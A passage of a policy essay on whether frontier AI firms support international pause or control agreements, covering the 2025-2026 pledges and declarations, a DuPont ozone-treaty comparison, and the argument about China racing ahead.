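In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Roussel and colleagues name Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers, none of whom runs a frontier firm. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but that warning didn't ask anyone to stop development.

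Amodei's proposals fall between the two. In September 2026, he suggested that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In November, he restated this as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported in early December that he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that it would last.

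By lengthening the American lead, export controls may give American firms more room to slow down. But in the model, a longer lead makes a pause less attractive to the follower, so the controls could also make China less willing to accept one.

In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two days later at the UN, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The firms were asking for international controls that the US government was much less enthusiastic about.

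On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but not Sakana AI, which had been on the Canadian list.

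The developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training. They also agreed to work with governments on sharing reports of serious incidents. On open-weight models, they stressed the benefits of open development and merely acknowledged that people can remove the safeguards, so Mistral and Hugging Face could sign without changing their business.

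Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Among the table's rows, it is closest to incident sharing, which firms have little reason to resist.

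Google and Meta had both signed the voluntary White House Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so they don't refuse voluntary pledges on principle. In December, Google also signed the Dumfries House Principles with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. These ten commitments grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Google may have stayed out of the Paris Call because its government did, or because the company disliked some of the terms.

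Two larger proposals are too new to show whether firms will support or resist them. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

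A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reports and independent checks during its 2027 G20 presidency (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). On the same day, OpenAI published its essay on keeping people in control and asked for shared limits. This request fits Burnham's principle but doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular treaty.

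### What the firms ask governments for

Anthropic's detailed requests to the American government have focused more on staying ahead of China than on a treaty with it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. These are public documents, so they can't show what the company says in private.

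The lobbying subjects mentioned earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic, such as cybersecurity and copyright, don't include an international agreement. This is weak evidence that the companies haven't lobbied for or against one, because American disclosures don't cover lobbying of foreign governments or the UN, and a broad heading can hide a specific request. The companies' public appeals for cooperation are much better documented than any lobbying on a treaty.

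### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Firms have sometimes supported a treaty restricting their own product. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont opposed restrictions for years. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and in September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half over about a decade.

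DuPont still resisted a full phase-out. In early March 1988, its chairman told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

DuPont had much to gain from a treaty. American regulators were under pressure to act, and a rule that applied only in the United States would have shifted sales to foreign producers. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if CFCs became scarce. But the timing of its promise in 1988 suggests that the science mattered too.

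AI firms may soon share the first of these motives. If the new Congress seems likely to restrict them anyway, they will have more reason to support an agreement that also binds their foreign competitors.

The comparison with DuPont fails because AI firms would have to give up much more. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the technology that a treaty would restrict. DuPont could also sell its customers a substitute. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a system that its developer could show to be safe, so a treaty that let developers advance once they had shown this would resemble the Montreal Protocol more than a ban would. It would reward the firm that was best at making its systems safe or, if the safety test were flawed, the firm that was best at passing it.

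Governments could also measure the damage to the ozone layer before it became irreversible, but they may get no such warning from a misaligned AI. CFCs came from a fairly small number of factories, which are harder to hide than software.

### The China objection

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence, according to Roussel and colleagues. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called for speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

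This is a strong argument against a unilateral halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint halt by the two countries would gain only a couple of years unless they could enforce it in other countries. But the argument doesn't count against an agreement that China also keeps, which is what most treaty supporters want.

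In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American racing could provoke it to start. They add that the United States might lose the race, that a race makes war more likely, and that either side could lose control of what it builds. Alibaba's plan is some evidence against their reading of China, but a company's ambitions aren't the same as its government's policy, in China or in the United States.

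How far Washington would need to trust Beijing depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. For two level states, the payoffs in Roussel and colleagues' model give these figures:

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to winning | Pause if the chance that the rival pauses is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 5 | 20% |

A government that takes the danger seriously can therefore accept fairly imperfect verification, while one that sees AI mainly as a contest needs verification to be nearly certain. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests the second attitude.

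Other critics want to start with modest steps. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to use their September talks to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, without expecting a treaty. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to prepare verification measures to make a later agreement possible. The White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. This is the easiest kind of agreement to honor because it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

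The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's plan, arguing that if the danger is as great as he says, rules can't apply only to a democratic coalition. It says the UN should start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. A UN process would include more countries than a deal between Washington and Beijing but might take longer.

A firm that dislikes a treaty has reason to cite competition from China, whether or not that is its real concern. Its response to an enforceable agreement that also bound Chinese developers would be better evidence of its motives. Amodei's reported willingness to consider a joint halt is some evidence that his concern about China is real, although he could still refuse one on the grounds that he doubts it would last. Even an agreement that leading firms in the US and China welcomed might be too lax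 to protect the public.
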